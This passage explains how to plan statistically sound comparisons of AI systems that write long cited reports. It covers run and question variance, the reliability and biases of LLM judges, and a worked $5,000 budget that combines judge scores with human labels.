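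Wang compares many pairs of models and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that variance from repeated runs is usually larger than variance from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the evaluator ignores that they answered the same problems. Pairing their results by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

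The two results are compatible, because Zhou and colleagues calculated the ceiling for one model's score, while Wang studied the gap between two models. Pairing removes the variation in question difficulty that both systems share, but not the random variation between each system's runs. If two systems each have a ceiling of 1.34, and their true success rates on single problems have a correlation of 0.8, the ceiling for the gap between them is about 2.7, and unlimited runs could narrow the gap's confidence interval by 39%. The worked example with 50 questions has a similar ceiling of 2.8. Temperature also matters, as Wang found that variation between runs tends to dominate at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, and Zhou and colleagues used 0.3 for most models.

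Neither study measured long answers with citations, so a developer can't take the ratio from either. But both support estimating it in a pilot before paying for many runs.

### How much judges vary on long cited answers

Several studies have had a judge grade the same long reports more than once. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), the score of a research report changed between two gradings with a standard deviation of about 4.1 points out of 100, which includes a small effect from using a shorter prompt the second time. The standard deviation for an average over 98 tasks was only 0.42 points.

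Judge noise of this size has little effect on a comparison. Judging alone would give the gap between two reports on one question a standard deviation of 5.8 points, compared with 25 points from all sources in the worked example. Eliminating judge noise would narrow the confidence interval by less than 3%.

Other benchmarks report even closer agreement between repeated judgments. In *ViDR* (2026), a judge scored each report three times, and the overall scores were within half a point of each other for 99% of reports. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), two rounds of judging citations in Chinese legal reports agreed with a kappa of 0.95. But *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini as its judge and found that the noise in repeated judging was about as large as the gaps between neighboring models in its ranking.

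Repeatability also depends on what the judge measures. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 105 reports five times each and calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of score variation due to consistent differences between reports. The table shows the results for reports by two models.

| Part of the score | Reports by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reports by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Support from cited text | 0.88 | 0.70 |
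| Quality of writing | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Overall | 0.71 | 0.61 |

The ICCs for writing are low probably because each model's reports were written about equally well, so even modest noise outweighed the differences between them. The judge wasn't especially erratic about writing, as its scores varied by 16% to 18% of their average, compared with 21% for citations. Like kappa, the ICC depends on the items as well as the judge.

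Averaging repeated grades helps most when a developer wants to know the quality of a single report. Averaging five grades would raise the overall ICC from 0.61 to about 0.89, according to the reliability formula for several raters. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) collected 50 verdicts per question and found little further improvement after about 20. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes spending more judge calls on the answers whose scores vary most, which limits the largest error on any single answer. When a developer wants to compare two averages, adding new questions usually helps more than repeating grades.

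### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

Repeated grading reveals and reduces only random error. Suppose a judge wrongly passes an unsupported claim 90% of the time. A majority vote of five calls will pass it 99% of the time, so repetition makes the error more consistent. If the judge passes the claim only 30% of the time, the same vote lowers the rate to 16%.

The judge in the DeepSurvey study scores consistently but often disagrees with experts (kappa = 0.65). Yang and colleagues found that its repeated scores varied by only 0.244% of their average, or about 0.02 points on a score of 8 out of 10, so very little of the disagreement can come from random variation in the judge.

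The errors a judge repeats across runs may also favor one verdict. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that accepted 10.4% of the checklist points that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. Rerunning this judge would mostly reproduce these errors, but rewriting the five lines might remove many of them.

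Using different judges reveals some errors that rerunning the same judge would miss. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench and grade all the answers, including their own. GPT-5.2 scored its own answers 0.47 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash's on a ten-point scale, while the other four judges scored Gemini's answers 0.11 to 0.19 points higher than GPT-5.2's.

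Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the judges, so that each grades an equal share of the answers. They resampled their data, using five judge calls per question for every method, and checked how often the winner differed from the full panel's choice. It differed in 51% of samples when one judge graded everything, in 27% when all five judges graded the same answer, and in 20% when each judge graded a different new answer. In a paired comparison, both systems' answers to a question should still go to the same judge. Rotation, like any panel, does not remove errors that all the judges share.

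Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also found that varying the judges helped more than repeating runs. On a 141-item safety benchmark, going from one judge and one prompt to three of each reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repetitions with the same three judges reduced it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost. These standard errors include the uncertainty from choosing a judge, so the result doesn't show that three judges agree better with people than one does.

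### Planning one comparison

Suppose a developer has $5,000 to find out whether system B writes better reports with citations than system A, and a large pool of questions already exists. Judging a report with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about $0.36 in *MMDeepResearch-Bench*, so assume $2 for generating and judging one answer. The experts in Hwang and colleagues' study needed about half an hour to rate several qualities of a report, so assume $30 for a human to label one answer. Running both systems once on a question and judging their answers then costs $4, and human labels for both answers cost $60.

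| Step | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 20 questions, two runs of each system | $160 |
| Pilot labels | One answer per system to each of the 20 questions | $1,200 |
| Main test | 160 new questions, one run of each system | $640 |
| Main labels | Both answers to 50 of the 160 questions | $3,000 |
| Total | | $5,000 |

The developer can estimate the run variance and the question variance from the pilot. For each question, the developer calculates the variance of each system's scores across its runs and adds the two systems' variances. The average of these sums over all questions is the run variance. To get the question variance, the developer subtracts half the run variance (because there are two runs) from the variance across questions of the average gap between the systems. Estimating the run variance from the total scores of complete runs is much less precise. In an example by Wang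 with 100 questions and five runs, that estimate had 500 times the variance of one calculated from single questions.

The pilot also shows whether the labeling instructions work. The developer can use its labels to improve the judge's prompt, so the main test uses new questions. Twenty labeled questions give only a rough estimate of ρ², the squared correlation between the human and judge gaps. If the estimate is 0.4, the true value could plausibly be from 0.07 to 0.70.

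The next choice is the number of runs. Zhou and colleagues derive the number that gives the most precise result for a given budget:

Best number of runs = √((run variance ÷ question variance) × (cost of a new question ÷ cost of a run))

The cost of a question is the cost of writing and checking it. If questions are free, it is best to run each one once and spend the rest of the money on running more questions. With the variances from the worked example and $4 per run of both systems, a question that costs $10 justifies about two runs and one that costs $50 about five. Extra runs also make sense when there are no more suitable questions. A test with only 80 questions, each run twice, could detect a gain of 6.5 points from the judge's scores. For the same cost, a test with 160 questions, each run once, could detect a gain of 5.5 points.

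Those 5.5 points assume that the judge makes no errors that favor one system, which is why the plan spends most of the money on human labels. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to plan for the corrected gap, which combines human labels with the judge's scores. For a paired comparison, their formula amounts to:

Variance of the corrected gap = variance of the human gaps × ((1 − ρ²) ÷ labeled questions + ρ² ÷ judged questions)

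With a ρ² of 0.4 and 160 judged questions, the 50 labeled questions are as informative as 69 labeled questions would be without a judge. Judging an unlimited number of questions would raise this to only about 83 (50 ÷ 0.6).

If the human gaps have a standard deviation of 0.25, the corrected comparison can detect a gain of 8.4 points. Without the judge, the smallest detectable gain would be 9.9 points with 50 labeled questions. Spending the main test's whole budget on labels would pay for about 57 questions and reduce this to 9.3 points, so the judge lowers the detectable gain by less than one point for the same money. The benefit depends on the true ρ², and across the plausible range from the pilot, 50 labeled questions with the judge would be as informative as 53 to 97 without it.

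The same formula shows how to divide the money between labels and judged questions. The corrected gap is most precise when:

Labeled questions ÷ judged questions = √(((1 − ρ²) ÷ ρ²) × (cost of running a question ÷ cost of labeling it))

Here the ratio is √(1.5 × 4 ÷ 60), or 0.32, close to 50 out of 160. Detecting a five-point gain at the same ratio would take about 143 labeled and 450 judged questions and cost about $10,400, excluding the pilot. A developer who can't afford this should use the $5,000 test only to look for large gains.

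Before generating any answers for the main test, the developer should write down the score that decides the comparison, the judge and its prompt, the numbers of questions, runs and labels, and the statistical test. The plan must also include a rule for scoring missing answers, since excluding them favors the less reliable system. The developer should randomly choose the 50 questions for people to label, and people should label the same answers that the judge graded.

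If there are several runs, the analysis should average them for each question and then compare those averages. Treating 50 questions with five runs each as 250 independent results would make the confidence interval in the worked example 36% too narrow and raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 21%. Zhou and colleagues found a larger error in their data, where intervals that pooled all runs were about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems.

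The plan should name the corrected gap as the main result, so that the developer can't switch to the judge's raw gap if that looks better. If the corrected interval includes zero, more runs won't help much. In this plan, about 83% of the variance of the corrected gap comes from the term for labeled questions, so most of the money for a follow-up test should go to human labels.
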